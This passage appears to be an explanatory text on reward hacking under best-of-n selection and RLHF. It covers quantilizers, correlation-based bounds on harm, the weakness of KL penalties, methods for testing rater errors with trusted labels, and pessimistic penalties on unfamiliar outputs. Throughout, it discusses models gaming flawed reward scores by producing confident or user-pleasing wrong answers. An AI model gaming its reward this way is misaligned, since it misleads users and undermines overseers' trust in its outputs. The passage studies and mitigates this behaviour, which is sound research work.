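Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with the same protection, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem with an agent whose only task is to make money on the stock market, whether or not this causes a crash. A quantilizer instead sorts the actions in a base distribution by their scores and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so expected harm is at most 1/q times its base level.

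A quantilizer with q = 1/10 therefore has the same worst-case factor as best-of-10. It gets the highest average score possible for that factor, because it makes each output in the top tenth ten times as likely to be picked and never picks the rest. If scores follow a bell curve, it raises the average score by 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.54 for best-of-10. A quantilizer with a factor of only about 6.5 would match best-of-10's average score. Drawing a hundred outputs and picking at random among the ten with the highest scores approximates the q = 1/10 quantilizer and also keeps the factor at 10.

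The quantilizer can do worse than best-of-10 when misleading answers are common. If a tenth of the answers are misleading and they fill the top tenth of the ranking, the quantilizer returns a misleading answer every time, while best-of-10 does so 65% of the time.

*When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, states the assumption that rules this case out. A teacher who writes a reward function may forget some failures, but she shouldn't leave out the mistakes she often makes herself. According to the post, nothing could assure good performance without this assumption. The assumption seems reasonable when the base distribution is the behaviour of a careful person who also writes the reward. It fails for the tenant's rater, who overrates a kind of mistake the model makes all the time.

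### A bound from correlation

The n-fold bound uses no information about the rater. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, add one fact about her, which is the correlation r between score and true value among outputs from the base distribution. It must be positive. They measure the distance from the base distribution by the chi-squared divergence, χ². KL divergence averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, whereas χ² averages the number of times itself and subtracts 1. They prove that

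(change in average V)/SD(V) ≥ (1/r) · [(change in average U)/SD(U) − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

To see why, we can rescale score and value to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the base distribution. The score minus r times the value then has variance 1 − r². Selection changes the average of any quantity, including this remainder, by its covariance with the multipliers. That covariance can't exceed the product of the remainder's standard deviation, √(1 − r²), and the multipliers', √χ². Any rise in the score beyond that product must come from the value term.

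For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores follow a bell curve, we can work out how high the correlation must be for the theorem to rule out harm.

| n | Rise in average score, in standard deviations | √χ² | Correlation that rules out harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.02 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22.3 | 0.99 |

These thresholds hold for any kind of dependence between error and value. A rater with a correlation of 0.7 can't make best-of-10 worse than a random draw, even if all her errors fall on confident wrong answers. Longer searches require a much higher correlation. One earlier rater overrated one answer in a thousand and ranked the rest perfectly. If she gives the overrated answers a 5, while the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, her correlation is 0.98. That is high enough to guarantee that selecting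 from a hundred candidates does no harm, but not from a thousand, where selection did slight harm.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case for a given correlation. With the score rescaled as before, and d standing for the rise in its average, the change in V is at least

r·d − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − d²)

standard deviations. This turns negative at the same correlations as in the table, so correlation alone can't justify a lower requirement. The rater who gave 0s and 8s shows how tight the formula is. Her correlation was 0.47, and best-of-3 with her scores lowered average value by 0.28 marks. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound allows a loss of 0.34, while Liu and colleagues' bound allows exactly 0.28. No rater with her scores and her correlation could have done more damage.

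Both theorems assume that the new distribution includes only outputs that the base distribution can also produce. Best-of-n always satisfies this assumption, but a trained model may not. As before, the relevant correlation is among answers to the same question, not pooled across questions.

### Why KL distance is not enough

In an earlier example, training raised the probability of certain outputs from one in a billion to one in a thousand, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. If those outputs are disasters worth −30,000, on a scale where ordinary outputs differ by about a point, the average falls by 30 points. KL stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the millionfold increase, which is only about 14. The χ² divergence depends on the increase itself and is about 1,000. A small KL therefore doesn't guarantee a small χ² or a small loss, although a small χ² does guarantee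 a small KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a KL penalty is too weak on very unusual outputs. They compare it with a χ² penalty by experiment, but don't prove that it fails for single answers. In their RLHF test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best penalty strength for each method, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the difference between the two penalties is hard to distinguish from chance. Almost all of the protection came from using either penalty instead of none. The experimenters needed the true reward to find the best strength.

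A theorem shows that, for systems that act over many steps, no penalty on the difference between a policy's choices and the base policy's at each step can guarantee an improvement, because small differences can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalties on the choices left the true reward at about the base level or slightly below it, while penalties on the situations the policy reached raised it well above that level.

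### How to test for dependence

Someone with trusted labels can measure the numbers that all of these bounds require. A trusted label is a judgment of an output's true value from a person or procedure that can check the output, such as a lawyer with enough time to review it.

The first step is to draw several outputs for each question from the model that will be used and have the ordinary rater score them. The trusted labeller then judges the same outputs without seeing the scores. For right-or-wrong tasks, the next step is to compare false positive rates, and separately true positive rates, across levels of some feature. Three features worth checking are how confident an output sounds, whether it agrees with the user's stated belief, and how hard the question is. Overall rates can hide differences between these levels, as they did for the grader that accepted most of the wrong answers that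 sounded confident.

Such comparisons need many labels. With 100 wrong answers in each group and rates near one half, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If 40% of outputs are wrong and half of those sound confident, the labeller has to check 500 outputs to get groups of that size.

True quality against n takes no extra sampling. Sort the m labelled answers to one question from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i has the top score in a random group of n with probability

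C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(m, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Weighting the true values by these probabilities, and then averaging over questions, gives the whole curve up to n = m. Its right-hand end is unreliable because it rests on the few answers with the highest scores.

To test only whether best-of-10 does harm, two labels per question are enough, one for the winner and one for a fresh draw. Over 400 questions with right-or-wrong answers, the average difference between the two has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If winners are reliably worse than fresh draws, then by the earlier argument the proxy's error is not independent of the true value.

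### Errors that do no harm

Some of the errors such a test finds may not matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward errors by their effect on training and find two kinds that are usually benign. If a bad output gets a wrong score that is still below the model's initial average, training generally won't make that output more common. A wrong score for an output the model hardly ever writes also has little effect over a limited period of training.

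Other errors speed up training. Suppose a model writes an excellent answer worth 1 in 1% of cases, a mediocre one worth ½ in 30%, and a worthless one otherwise. The average reward is 0.16. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, training pushes each answer up or down in proportion to its probability times its advantage over the average. The push on the mediocre answer (0.30 × 0.34) is about twelve times as strong as the push on the excellent one (0.01 × 0.84), so the model can get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. If the rater wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01, and only the excellent answer gets an upward push.

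This rater's error depends on true value in a way that helps. The proofs cover simplified models with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also tested the idea on language models, using measures of reward-model accuracy that count harmful errors more heavily. These measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes weak.

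Best-of-n has no such beneficial errors, because scoring by true value already gives the best result at every n. Some errors are harmless, though. At n = 10, the winner comes from the lower half of the ranking only about once in a thousand times, so an error that only moves a bad answer within that half changes almost nothing. The rater's error on the tenant's brisk answer is harmful in both settings, because the model often writes such answers and the rater puts them near the top.

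### Choosing n from labelled data

If true quality rises and then falls with n, the natural response is to stop at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues, who distinguished four shapes for this curve, provide an algorithm called HedgeTune that looks for the peak. It takes a set of outputs that have both proxy and true scores, replaces each proxy score with its rank u between 0 and 1, and solves

∫ V(u) · (1 + n ln u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

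where V(u) is the true reward at rank u. The left side is the slope of the curve at n. In the earlier example with true reward proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the equation reduces to n² = 156, so the solution is about 12.5, between the two best whole numbers.

The gentler rule in their first experiment was soft best-of-n, which the same algorithm can tune. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, the score has no effect, and when λ is very large, the rule is effectively ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ reached the peak true reward without the later decline.

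HedgeTune relies on the claim that the curve has at most one turning point. In the earlier counterexample to that claim, HedgeTune could return either the local peak near n = 3 or the lowest point near n = 28, so plotting the curve as well is safer.

Using a single n for all questions is also a compromise. If selection helps on most questions but does harm on those where the user holds a false belief, the n that works best on average will still do harm on those questions.

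### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

Another approach keeps n large but lowers the scores of outputs that the reward model is unlikely to judge well. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unlike those it trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the score. The training responses don't need trusted labels.

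They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chose among 512 candidates. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, MATH-500 has harder ones, and BigBench-Hard has varied reasoning tasks. The small network was trained only on GSM8K.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
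| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with pessimism | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Pessimism alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model alone peaked at 79.3% with fewer candidates and then declined, so the combination also beat the best result from stopping early. More surprisingly, choosing the most typical response without judging its quality (last row) did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks, where the reward model's scores made selection worse.

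The method assumes that the reward model is accurate on typical responses, so it helps most with strange outputs that get high scores. A short search already limits that danger. The penalty would barely lower the score of a brisk wrong answer of a kind that the model writes one time in ten, because such an answer is typical. It might also lower the score of an unusually good answer because the answer is unusual.

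### Where trusted labels run out

Every method here except the n-fold bound and the pessimistic penalty needs trusted labels to set up, and even those two depend on a claim about the base distribution that only trusted labels can confirm. These labels are easiest to get for tasks like arithmetic, where a checker can replace the rater. They are scarcest for long documents, obscure law and personal advice, where raters have to rely on tone and agreement. The same shortage limits the penalty for agreement discussed earlier.

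Labels from a better-paid rater may not solve this. Suppose the ordinary rater accepts 60 of 100 wrong answers written in a confident tone and 20 of 100 wrong answers written plainly. An expert catches every plain mistake but is fooled by 50 of the 60 confident ones that fooled the rater. The expert therefore marks 50 confident answers as wrong, and the rater accepted 10 of those, or 20%. The rater also accepted 20% of the plain ones, so the test shows no dependence on tone. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the source of true scores, which carries the same risk if that model makes the same mistakes as the proxy.

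AI assistance can ease the shortage by making more outputs checkable. Experiments that vary only an answer's stated confidence, like the one on reward models described earlier, need no trusted labels, but they show only that the rater responds to confidence.

Researchers can also use questions whose answers they know and keep the rater from checking the answers. Wen and colleagues did this by giving readers three minutes for a long passage. The results apply to questions that nobody can answer only if confidence and correctness are related in the same way for both kinds of question. In the earlier legal example, that relation reversed between well-known and obscure law.
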